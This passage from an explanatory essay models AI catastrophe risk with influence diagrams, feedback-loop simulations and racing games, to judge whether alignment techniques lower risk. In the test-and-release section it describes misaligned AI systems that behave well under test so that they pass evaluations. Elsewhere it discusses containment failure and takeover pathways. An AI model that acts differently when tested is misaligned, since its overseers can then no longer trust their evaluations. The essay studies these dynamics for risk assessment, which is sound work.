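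To compute the expected result of an option, the analyst fixes the decision node at that option and works forward through the tables. She then averages the value node over every combination of outcomes, weighting each by its probability. In the five-event model, the value node is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the total risk. The best option has the lowest average.

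### Two diagrams of the five-event model

The simplest diagram has a decision node, "adopt the technique", with arrows to M, D, C and R. No arrows lead to N. All five events have arrows to the catastrophe. M, D, C and R each have one probability if the technique is adopted and another if it is not. Total risk is 0.0462 without the technique and 0.0586 with it, as before.

In this diagram, the rival responds to the technique itself. But a rival may see only the leader's products and know nothing about its training methods, in which case the arrow to R should start at D. Suppose the rival rushes 36.7 percent of the time if the leader deploys widely and 3.3 percent of the time if it doesn't. R is then 0.20 when D is 0.50 and 0.30 when D is 0.80, so all five events have the same probabilities as before, with or without the technique. Total risk is slightly lower than in the first diagram, at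 0.0447 without the technique and 0.0580 with it, because the two routes to catastrophe are more likely to be open at the same time.

The choice of diagram matters more if a regulator lets the leader adopt the technique but holds deployment at its old rate of 0.50. In the first diagram, the rival hurries anyway and total risk is 0.0488, which is higher than if the leader had done nothing. In the second, limiting deployment also removes the rival's reason to hurry, so risk is only 0.0376, below the do-nothing level. An analyst who knew only how often each event happened before and after the leader adopted the technique could not tell which diagram was right, because she would also need to know what the rival was reacting to.

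### A test between alignment and release

In both diagrams, the leader is as likely to deploy a misaligned system as an aligned one. Real companies test their systems before release and sometimes hold one back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A diagram that includes this testing has an arrow from alignment to the test result and another from the test result to release.

Suppose 20 percent of a company's systems are misaligned. Its tests pass 95 percent of aligned systems and 40 percent of misaligned ones, and the company releases whatever passes. It then releases 84 percent of its systems (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40). The misaligned systems that pass make up 8 percent of all its systems.

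| | No technique | Technique, tests work as before | Technique, tests miss more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of misaligned systems that pass | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Systems released | 84% | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| Systems both misaligned and released | 8% | 4% | 8% |

In the middle column, the technique halves misalignment without affecting the tests, so the company releases half as many misaligned systems. In the last column, the technique also trains the remaining misaligned systems to behave well under test. Their pass rate doubles, which cancels the benefit, and the company releases more systems in total than in the other columns.

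Shachter and Heckerman call a decision a *direct intervention* on a variable if it affects everything else only through that variable. In their example, a software upgrade is not a direct intervention on the bugs fixed, because it also introduces new ones. The technique is a direct intervention on alignment in the middle column but not in the last, where it also has an arrow to the test result.

A rise in the release rate isn't enough to show whether that second arrow exists. If the company adopts the technique and its release rate rises from 84 to 89.5 percent, the technique may have halved misalignment from 20 to 10 percent. In that case, 4 percent of all systems are misaligned and released. But the release rate would also rise to 89.5 percent if the technique left misalignment at 20 percent and raised the share of misaligned systems that pass from 40 to 67.5 percent. Then 13.5 percent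 of all systems would be misaligned and released, more than three times as many.

The analyst therefore most needs to estimate the arrow from the technique to the test result for systems that are still misaligned. Neither release records nor average test scores can supply this estimate. The company could train some models with a known fault, apply the technique to half of them, and count how many in each half pass. But the planted faults might be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

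Real tests probably fall between the five-event model, where misalignment has no effect on release, and Pilditch's network, where visible misalignment almost rules it out. A technique may change how good the tests are.

### Setting a release and observing one

As with the earlier ban on wide deployment, a release decision is evidence about a system only if the company made it freely. Without the technique, the company releases 84 of every 100 systems, of which 8 are misaligned, and holds back 16, of which 12 are misaligned. An outsider who starts with a 20 percent estimate that a system is misaligned should therefore lower it to 9.5 percent if she sees the company release the system, and raise it to 75 percent if she sees the company hold it back.

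If a government orders the company to release a system regardless of its test result, the estimate stays at 20 percent. Shachter and Heckerman draw the order as an extra decision node. One of its options, "idle", lets release depend on its usual causes, and each of the others sets release to a particular value.

Confusing the two calculations could lead a company to drop tests it needs. It might find that only 9.5 percent of its released systems were misaligned and conclude that its slow, expensive tests were unnecessary. Without those tests, the figure would rise to 20 percent.

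### Interventions in a model of superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines a fault tree with an influence diagram so that the model can include interventions. The tree's top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it is far more intelligent than people. This catastrophe requires six conditions. Three concern power: such self-improvement is possible, someone builds the first self-improving system, and containment fails. The other three concern goals: people fail to make the system's goals safe, the system does not make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

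The interventions are decision nodes. They include review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, and confinement of AI systems. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from an intervention to each basic event it affects, because its effect may differ between events. For instance, a review board might easily stop a large dedicated project but have little power over a system that emerges from existing computer networks.

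In the diagram, the decision to encourage safety research has 30 arrows, one for each combination of approach, type of failure and timing. The three approaches to safe goals are mathematical proof, training the system while it improves itself, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways, such as a flawed theory or a coding error, and each failure can come before or during self-improvement.

All 30 arrows lead to failures to make the goals safe, and none to the creation of the self-improving system, although safety research might make such a system easier to build or more attractive to launch. Barrett and Baum say their arrows are only illustrative and that interventions can affect other events too. They also discuss some side effects in the text. For example, enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with AI, but enhanced people might build unsafe AI themselves. Their method can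 include such effects, but an analyst who filled in the diagram as drawn could find only benefits from safety research. The model doesn't yet rank the interventions because it has no probabilities.

They were also unsure how some events combine, so they marked two gates "AND/OR?". One joins the failures of four types of safety measure that developers could build in before launch, such as safe goals and stable goals. If any one measure is enough for safety, trouble occurs only when all four fail, and the gate is an AND. If safety requires all four, a single failure can cause trouble, and the gate is an OR.

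Suppose each of the four measures fails independently with probability 0.50. The chance of trouble is then 0.06 with an AND gate and 0.94 with an OR gate. If one measure were certain to succeed, the first figure would fall to zero but the second only to 0.88. A funder who didn't know which gate was right would therefore gain little from more precise estimates for the four measures. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate and running the model both ways.

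### The Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument

In 2023, researchers in the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built an influence diagram of Joseph Carlsmith's argument in Analytica and put it online, where anyone could enter their own estimates. Its core is a chain of six propositions, each conditional on the ones before:

1. People will be able to build systems that combine advanced capabilities, planning and an understanding of their own strategic position.
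2. Developers will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth deploying.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. This will end with humanity permanently losing power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's estimates multiply to a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. The project also entered estimates from experts who had reviewed his report, and the median risk implied by their answers was 9.15 percent. Their answers varied greatly, and a few reviewers didn't accept the six-part breakdown.

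To represent this disagreement, the modellers treated the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample from a wider population of experts. They fitted a bell curve to the log-odds of each question's answers, then drew from the six curves many times. In the resulting distribution, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent and one in twenty above 27 percent.

They then tested how the answer changed with the amount of disagreement. As they widened the curves around Carlsmith's estimates, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean hardly moved. A decision based on expected results depends on the mean, so the lower median does not imply that the world is safer when we know less about it.

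A product of two factors behaves the same way. If each factor is 0.50, the product is 0.25. If each is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.90, the possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The median drops to 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25. The modellers noted that the effect on the median reverses if the argument lists the conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. The lower median therefore results from how Carlsmith arranged the argument and is not evidence of safety.

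The mean is stable because the model treats the six answers as unrelated. If the same people tend to be pessimistic about everything, the mean rises, as it did for the two valves of the same make. The modellers acknowledged that the answers were probably correlated but didn't estimate how strongly.

The model has a bigger gap when it is used to judge an alignment technique, because the user enters each proposition's probability separately. If she halves the third to represent better alignment, the other five stay the same and the chain's risk halves too. She would have to work out for herself whether the technique also made systems more capable or more attractive to deploy, and change those entries by hand.

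Participants in a workshop on the model made the related criticism that it did not make clear that detecting misalignment should affect deployment. They suggested splitting the third proposition into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also pointed out that even if alignment is hard, a careful leader might have an aligned system while reckless competitors did not. The later probabilities then have to cover worlds with and without an aligned system that could help with defence. A separate node for each developer, like M and N in the five-event model, would make those cases easier to distinguish.

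### What is it worth to find out?

An influence diagram can also help a funder decide whether to pay for research before making a choice. The *value of information* is how much better she can expect to do if she learns something first. *Agent Incentives* (2021) credits Howard (1966) with the first definition.

Suppose an analyst using the first five-event diagram thinks that the technique's side effects are equally likely to be absent or at full strength. Risk with the technique is then either 0.0321 or 0.0586, an average of 0.0454. Risk without it is 0.0462, so she should adopt it, but this lowers her expected risk by only 0.0008. If she could find out the truth first, she would adopt the technique if the side effects were absent and reject it if they were at full strength. Her expected risk would then be the average of 0.0321 and 0.0462, or 0.0392. Finding out first would therefore lower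 her expected risk by a further 0.0062, more than seven times the reduction from adopting the technique without knowing.

Real studies can be wrong. If a study gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, she should still follow its result, and her expected risk would be 0.0418. The study would lower her expected risk by about 0.0036, a little over half the reduction she would get from certainty.

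Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however important its subject. C has the highest Fussell-Vesely importance in the five-event model, but learning the true base value of C would not help the analyst decide whether to adopt the technique. C multiplies total risk for both options, so it doesn't affect which is lower, provided that the technique raises it by the same percentage. With full side effects, the technique raises risk by 27 percent whether C starts at 0.10 or 0.50. (The size of C would matter again if she had to weigh the change in risk against the cost of the technique.)

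The analyst can sometimes rule out a study before she has any numbers, if the diagram's arrows show that its result could not bear on the outcome. *Agent Incentives* proves that the established test for this, which uses only the arrows, can't be improved. That test would not rule out C, because an arrow runs from C to the catastrophe. C's value is zero here because of the arithmetic.

Shachter and Heckerman compare the value of information with the *value of control*, the most a decision-maker should pay an imaginary wizard to control an uncertain variable for her. Fussell-Vesely importance is closely related to the value of control. A wizard who made M impossible would remove 0.0282 of risk, which is 61 percent of the total, and that percentage is M's Fussell-Vesely score. The score is a good guide to what a funder would pay the wizard, who directly changes only M. It is not a guide to what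 she should pay for a technique with side effects or for a study.

### Running competing diagrams side by side

The two five-event diagrams differ in what the rival responds to. An analyst who lacks good evidence for choosing between them can run both. The table compares four options, including the project described earlier that lowers the rival's chance of misalignment, N, from 0.30 to 0.20.

| Option | Risk if the rival responds to the technique | Risk if the rival responds to deployment |
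|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0462 | 0.0447 |
| Adopt the technique | 0.0586 | 0.0580 |
| Adopt it and hold deployment at 0.50 | 0.0488 | 0.0376 |
| Improve the rival's alignment | 0.0408 | 0.0398 |

In both diagrams, adopting the technique without a limit on deployment is the worst option, and improving the rival's alignment is better than doing nothing. A funder can rely on those comparisons without knowing how the rival behaves. The third option is the best in one diagram but worse than doing nothing in the other.

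Experts at a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues increasingly agreed that AI risk modelling needs several models of this kind. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or influence diagrams suit a given AI risk. They argue that it may matter more for models to agree on the ranking of interventions than on the amount of risk, and that disagreements between models show which assumptions matter most. They add that different questions may need different models. An analyst may want deliberately high estimates to check whether a system crosses a risk limit, while rougher estimates may be enough to choose between safety measures.

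She can also combine the diagrams by giving each a weight. With equal weights, improving the rival's alignment has the lowest average risk, 0.0403. Adopting the technique with a limit on deployment is better only if she is more than about 79 percent confident that the rival responds to deployment. If she could choose only one option, learning which diagram was right would lower the average risk by about 0.001. This is much less than the 0.0062 in the previous example because improving the rival's alignment is a fairly good choice under either diagram.

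Weather forecasters set such weights by how well each model has predicted past weather. Jackson and colleagues recommend the forecasters' approach as an example for AI, but there are no past AI catastrophes to score the models against, so the weights would be a matter of judgement. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share a mistake. Both five-event diagrams, for instance, leave out the release gate, treat M and N as independent, and omit the possibility that a rival's rush makes the leader deploy sooner. Adding an arrow from R to D in the second diagram would create a loop with the existing arrow from D to R, and influence diagrams don't allow loops.

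## How do feedback loops change the result over time?

Influence diagrams rule out loops, such as the one between the rival's rush and the leader's deployment, because they have no dates to show which event comes first. In a model with dates, the rival's rush this year can affect the leader's deployment next year, which can affect the rival's rush the year after. *System dynamics* is a method for building such models. The analyst writes down how each quantity changes from one date to the next, and a computer simulates the result.

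### Stocks, flows and delays

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as a company's computer chips or the public's trust in its products. A *flow* is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. The simulation repeats one sum at every step:

stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow

If a developer owns 100,000 chips, buys 40,000 a year and scraps 10,000, it will own 130,000 next year. If it then halves its purchases to 20,000, it will still own 140,000 the year after. Cutting the inflow slows a stock's growth, but the stock shrinks only when the outflow exceeds the inflow.

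A *delay* is the time between a cause and its effect. Data centres take time to build, and legislatures take time to pass laws.

A *feedback loop* is a chain of influences that returns to where it started. A *reinforcing loop* adds to the initial change, while a *balancing loop* counteracts it.

The most important reinforcing loop here involves a developer's income. When an alignment technique makes a system safer, customers trust it with more of their work, so the developer deploys it more widely and earns more. The developer spends the revenue on computing power to train a more capable system, which customers want even more.

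Regulation can form a balancing loop. Wider deployment leads to more incidents, incidents bring regulation, and regulation slows deployment. A good alignment technique may weaken this loop by preventing some of the incidents that would have prompted regulators to act.

Better models also speed up safety research, which lowers the danger from each system. This loop holds back the hazard and not capability.

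### How much a loop multiplies an effect

The *loop gain*, g, is the fraction of a change that comes back after one trip round the loop. Suppose a technique raises deployment by 10 percent, and the extra revenue funds new capability that raises deployment by another 5 percent. The gain is then 0.5. The next two trips add 2.5 percent and 1.25 percent, and the total increase approaches 20 percent.

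In general, if the direct effect (here, the change before any feedback) is e, the total is

e + ge + g²e + … = e / (1 − g)

The formula also follows from writing the total effect as x = e + gx, where e is the direct effect and gx is what the loop returns, and solving for x to get x = e/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 doubles the direct effect. A balancing loop has a negative gain, and a gain of −0.5 cuts the effect to two thirds, because 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. With a gain of 1 or more, each pass around the loop returns at least as much as went in, so the effect grows until something outside the loop stops it.

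Feedback of this size could make the technique in the five-event model raise total risk after it first appeared to lower it. An analyst who measured its side effects soon after the leader adopted it might find them half as strong as assumed earlier. She would then calculate a total risk of 0.0446, slightly below the original 0.0462, and approve the technique. If loops with a gain of 0.5 later doubled the rises in D, C and R, total risk would climb to 0.0586, above the original.

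Early data are least informative about the eventual effect of the strongest loops. If each trip around the loop takes two years, then after four years a loop with a gain of 0.5 has multiplied the direct effect by 1.75, close to its eventual 2. A loop with a gain of 0.9 has multiplied it by 2.71, far below its eventual 10. Precise estimates of the gain also matter more as it nears 1, because an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the eventual multiplier from 10 to 20.

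When several loops pass through the same variable, their gains add. A revenue loop with a gain of 0.5 and a regulatory loop with a gain of −0.3 have a combined gain of 0.2, which multiplies the direct effect by 1.25. If customers respond within months and regulators take years, the effect on deployment will first rise towards twice the direct effect, then fall back towards 1.25 times.

A feedback loop with gain g below 1 can enlarge or shrink the settled effect on a variable but can't change its sign, because 1 − g is positive. A technique can help at first and harm later only if it affects risk by two routes that work at different speeds.

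### A technique that helps for seven years

Suppose a technique halves the *hazard* per unit of deployment, where hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe would occur. It also makes the product more attractive, so deployment grows by 40 percent a year instead of 20. Let the first year's hazard be 1 percent without the technique. After t years of growth, the annual hazard is

without the technique: 1% × 1.2ᵗ

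with the technique: 0.5% × 1.4ᵗ

| Year | Annual hazard without | Annual hazard with | Cumulative without | Cumulative with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.50% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.44% | 0.98% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 2.07% | 1.92% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 2.49% | 2.69% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| 7 | 2.99% | 3.76% | 12.9% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 3.58% | 5.27% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 5.16% | 10.33% | 26.0% | 34.9% |

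Annual hazard is higher with the technique than without it from the sixth year onward, and cumulative hazard is higher from the eighth. A funder who cares about the next five years should therefore support the technique, while one who cares about the next ten should not, even if both agree on every number in the table.

A bigger safety gain postpones the crossing but doesn't prevent it. The ratio between the two annual hazards grows by a factor of 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17, each year, so the crossing comes after 4.5 years if the technique halves the hazard per unit, and after 15 years if it removes 90 percent. The crossing would also come much later if the technique had less effect on growth. If deployment grew at 25 percent a year instead of 40, halving the hazard per unit would postpone the crossing for 17 years.

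Deployment can't grow by 40 percent a year forever, and a low enough ceiling prevents the reversal. If deployment stops at four times its first-year level, hazard with the technique never rises above 2 percent a year and is always lower than hazard without it. With a ceiling of ten times, the technique has the higher cumulative hazard from the eighth year through the tenth. Cumulative hazard without the technique then catches up, and is higher from the eleventh year on.

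Continued safety progress would also prevent the crossing. After the initial halving, hazard per unit would have to keep falling by at least 14 percent a year, since 1.4 × 0.857 = 1.2. Only progress that would not have happened without the technique counts, because improvements that lower hazard equally on both paths do not change when the paths cross.

The example also depends on the technique raising the growth rate of deployment. If the technique instead raised deployment once by 60 percent and growth then returned to 20 percent, annual hazard would be 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of what it would have been without the technique in every year. Whether better alignment raises the level of deployment or its growth rate matters more here than the exact size of the first response, and a single release decision, such as OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra, can't show which it does.

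### From a simulation to a probability

A simulation of deployment and revenue doesn't by itself give the chance of a catastrophe. The analyst can connect it to a risk model in two ways.

She can make the hazard rate depend on the simulated variables, as in the last example, and add it up over time to get the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. After ten years, this probability is 23 percent without the technique and 29 percent with it.

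Alternatively, she can use the simulation to set the basic events' probabilities for each year and recompute the fault tree. She can then combine the yearly totals with the OR formula to get the probability of at least one catastrophe by a given year.

We treat each total in the five-event model as one year's risk. The technique halves M immediately, but its side effects on D, C and R build up over five years, in steps of a quarter of their full strength.

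| Year | Strength of side effects | That year's risk | Risk so far, with the technique | Risk so far, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.045 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.051 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.059 | 0.206 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.059 | 0.252 | 0.247 |

The technique lowers cumulative risk over any period up to five years, although annual risk is above its old level from the fourth year on. Nothing in this version grows without limit, so delay alone is enough to make whether the technique lowers cumulative risk depend on the time horizon.

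Combining the years this way treats each year as independent. That is doubtful for M, because a developer whose system is misaligned this year may well have the same problem next year. As with the two valves of the same make, the simulation should carry such a condition forward instead of redrawing it each year.

### Airline maintenance

Risk analysts have joined simulations to fault trees before. Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh (2009), in *Incorporating organizational factors into probabilistic risk assessment*, combined system dynamics with three static methods and applied the result to airline maintenance. The static methods match those in *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*. Event sequence diagrams, which resemble event trees, describe the possible accidents. Fault trees trace the equipment failures behind them, and Bayesian networks trace the human and organisational causes.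 A system dynamics layer underneath represents the feedback loops and delays that the static methods can't.

Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi works through an earlier version in detail in *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis* (2007). Her simulation tracks managers' commitment to safety, technicians' commitment, hiring, training and the airline's finances. It calculates the probability of technician error at each date, using a method from the nuclear industry that starts with a standard error rate for the type of task and adjusts it for experience, morale and time pressure. This probability is an input to a Bayesian network for maintenance quality. The network's output sets the rate of maintenance-related engine failure in a fault tree, and the fault tree's output is used in a scenario in which an aircraft loses power in one engine while landing.

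Two of her loops have close counterparts in AI. In the first, a reinforcing loop, an airline short of money puts more pressure on its technicians and trains them less. They make more mistakes, and the resulting incidents drive away customers and worsen the shortage. In the second, which counteracts the first, managers who see errors rising pay more attention to safety. But they respond late and relax once errors have fallen, so errors rise again.

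Over fifteen simulated years, commitment and errors therefore move in cycles. In another run, errors stay low for about seven years, management loses interest in safety, and errors later reach higher peaks. An alignment technique that reduced visible incidents might make an AI company complacent in the same way, but the airline simulation doesn't show how strong that effect would be.

The method is much more impressive than its numerical results. Total accident risk varied by only about half a percent over the fifteen years, and Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi warned against drawing conclusions from the risk values because the example covers only the technicians' part in maintenance. She also assumed values for the multipliers that link errors to the airline's finances, and listed how long financial trouble takes to lead to unsafe behaviour as an open question. AI modellers would also lack measurements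 of these multipliers and delays, and they would have far fewer companies to study.

### The safety range and the capability frontier

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes, without equations, a similar contest between growth and safety. An AI developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

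Safety research extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely. Developers also need risk evaluation, to know where the capability frontier and the limit of that range are, and what Carlsmith calls *capability restraint*, the ability to hold the frontier back when safety requires it.

An alignment technique can raise the level of capability a developer can safely reach and still leave the developer at greater risk. Suppose AI systems are safe up to a capability of 10 on some scale, and the developer's most capable system is at 8. A technique raises the limit to 12, and the developer, now richer and more confident, builds a system at 11. The safety margin has shrunk from 2 to 1. If the developer's tests overstate the limit by 1.5 both times, the true limit has risen only from 8.5 to 10.5, and the new system exceeds it although the old one was safe.

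Carlsmith lists several simplifications in this picture, including treating capability as one dimension and safety as a single line. The single line is the more serious problem for a risk model, because the hazard probably rises gradually as a developer nears its limit rather than jumping from zero when the developer crosses it. He also notes that one cautious developer is not enough if others cross their own limits.

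*AI for AI safety*, a sequel by Carlsmith, describes two competing feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, developers use the systems they can already run safely to improve safety research, risk evaluation and restraint, which lets them run more powerful systems safely. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AI takes over capability research while safety research still has to wait for people, Carlsmith thinks the frontier will probably soon leave the range developers can run safely, unless they hold back a great deal. By the same arithmetic as in the horizon example, a frontier that starts at half the safety limit and grows by 40 percent a year crosses the limit after 4.5 years if the limit grows by 20 percent a year.

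Carlsmith suggests slowing down in a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but can't yet disempower humanity. An earlier pause would give researchers more time but little help from AI, while a later one would mean working with systems that could take over. He assumes that developers can hold back only for a limited time in total. He doubts this assumption, because practicing restraint early might make later restraint easier, and because a company that races toward dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment deserves some suspicion.

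The strength of the safety loop depends partly on whether safety research needs time or better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before the next replaces it, so they expect less safety progress at every level of capability. They also acknowledge the opposing argument that safety researchers need frontier systems to study and work with, so slowing the frontier slows them too. Both effects can operate at once. Doubling the speed of development leaves safety progress at each level unchanged only if safety research also happens twice as fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that legislation and other social responses are unlikely to speed up that much.

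A reader commented on *AI for AI safety* that Carlsmith's categories organize the debate well but don't fit the real problems. That seems harsh, but the safety range does lack an agreed unit of measurement, so a modeler can't yet estimate its growth rate from data.

### A model of pausing AI

Four participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to put many of these loops into one simulation. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes its three layers. "Reality" contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. It feeds "Perception", which covers present and future harms. Perception feeds "Response", where public concern, activism and industry influence shape regulation. Regulation in turn affects development.

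In the model, greater AI capability brings better tools and more investment, which increase capability further. More advanced AI also helps safety research, but safety and capability work compete over how control methods are used. Greater capability also increases harm, which angers the public and leads to regulation. Activists speed up regulation, while companies with an interest in growth obstruct it. Growth strengthens this obstruction because an economy that depends on AI has more money for lobbying against a pause.

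Harm must go through many steps before it leads to regulation, and some of the pressure to regulate is lost at each one. If each of six steps passes on 80 percent of the pressure, only 26 percent remains at the end. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore see value in modest transparency laws that reduce the number of steps, and in anything that increases the pressure, such as politicians who act before voters demand it.

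Their clearest result comes from a smaller model with just two stocks, a growing capacity and a limiter that responds to it. The outcome depends on how fast the gap between them turns into new limits, compared with how fast capacity accelerates. If the ratio of these rates is below 1, capacity grows exponentially. At exactly 1 it grows in a straight line, and above 1 it levels off. Two equations are enough to reproduce this:

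growth of capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

growth of limiter = b × (capacity − limiter)

The gap then changes at the rate a − b, so it closes only if b is larger than a. If it closes and the limiter started at zero, capacity levels off at r/(r − 1) times its starting value, where r is b/a. That multiple is 2 when r is 2, 5 when r is 1.25 and 11 when r is 1.1. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because AI capability could level off far above the safety range. Delay raises the final level further. If a is 0.4 a year and the limiter does nothing for the first two years, capacity more than doubles in that time, and its final level more than doubles too.

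An alignment technique could change both rates. Suppose a starts at 0.40 and b at 0.50. The technique brings in revenue that raises a to 0.45. It also prevents incidents, which reduces public demand for regulation and lowers b to 0.45. The ratio b/a drops from 1.25 to 1, and capacity no longer levels off. The technique may still be worth having if it makes each system safe enough, but the analyst would have to count the lost regulation among its drawbacks.

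WillPetillo and colleagues did not run a sensitivity analysis of the full model, which would have shown which results hold up when its inputs vary over reasonable ranges. They call this the natural next step and say limits of time and software prevented it. Until someone does it, a reader can't tell which of the model's results depend on a few guessed numbers. The team also revised the model when it produced outcomes they found implausible. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it means the model's agreement with their expectations is not independent evidence that those expectations are right.

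The modelers anticipate the criticism that putting exact numbers on poorly understood ideas makes those ideas look settled. They answer that they can specify a model precisely without being confident in it. Having to write equations exposed assumptions they had never examined, and their list of known unknowns grew as they worked. They consider the causal diagram their main product and the simulated curves mostly a check on its consistency.

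This is a good reason to build the model, but a weaker reason to show its curves to a policymaker who did not take part. A funder also can't use curves that serve only as a consistency check to compare two alignment techniques. She would need measured rates, or at least defensible ranges for them. She would also need to know how the rates change when companies see what their competitors are doing, since a developer can choose its speed strategically instead of following a fixed equation.

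## How much of a safety gain do competing developers give back?

In the five-event model, the analyst assumes that the rival's chance of rushing, R, rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Game theory offers a way to calculate this increase instead. A developer deciding how fast to go weighs the extra danger of speed against a better chance of coming first. An alignment technique that reduces the danger will therefore usually change the developer's best speed.

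The *offset* is the fraction of the direct safety gain lost because developers or users respond to it:

offset = (risk after the response − risk with no response) / (original risk − risk with no response)

An offset of 0 means nobody responds, an offset of 1 means the response cancels the gain, and above 1 the technique does net harm. A negative offset means developers become more careful and add to the gain. In the five-event model, halving M lowers total risk from 0.0462 to 0.0321. If R then rises to 0.30 and nothing else changes, total risk is 0.0407, so the assumed racing link has an offset of 0.61.

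### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams share the same level of *enmity*, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

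Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

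The teams' choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When µ and enmity e are both 1, two teams choose precautions of 0.50 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.20 and the risk is 80 percent. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues did not put an alignment technique into this race, but it takes only one more number to do so. Let a technique multiply the danger at every level of precautions by k, so that the winner causes a disaster with probability k × (1 − s). Solving the two-team race again, with µ and e at 1, gives these results:

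| Danger that remains, k | Precautions chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25% |

A technique that removes a fifth of the danger raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent, because skipping precautions becomes less dangerous and the teams skip more of them. If they had kept their old precautions, the risk would have dropped to 40 percent, so the offset is 200 percent. Once the teams have no precautions left to give up, further improvements lower the risk, but the technique has to remove more than half of the danger to bring the risk below the original 50 percent.

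A technique that reduces how much precautions slow a team has the opposite effect. If full precautions lower a team's score by half as much as before, the race is equivalent to one with µ doubled. Two teams then take full precautions, and the risk falls from 50 percent to zero. Researchers might call either technique an advance in alignment, but a single race parameter could not represent both.

This model of the race is crude because every team moves once and can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Its result about information also depends on the set-up. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the risk in the first example rises from 50 to 67 percent.

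### When safer technology gets used more

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two states to deploy a risky technology. Each state has some chance of learning more about the technology in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it carries a higher risk of disaster, and a disaster would hurt the rival as well. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, which is a reason to wait.

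In the example with low enmity (0.3), both states deploy the powerful version at every stage of the race if each deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and both states use the weaker version if they draw level. Safety research that lowers this probability from 21 to 16 percent therefore leads both states to deploy the powerful version at every stage, which raises the overall risk of disaster.

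To see why, suppose a state is choosing between a weaker and a more powerful version of an AI system. A disaster would do the state 1 unit of harm, and losing the race would do it 0.3. The weaker version has a 1 percent risk of disaster. The powerful version has a 20 percent risk but lowers the chance of losing by 50 percentage points, a benefit of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Its extra risk adds 0.19 of expected harm, so the state uses the weaker version. If research lowers the powerful version's risk to 10 percent, the added harm falls to 0.09 and the state switches, which raises its risk of disaster from 1 percent to 10 percent. The research would have made the state safer only if it had lowered the powerful version's risk below 1 percent.

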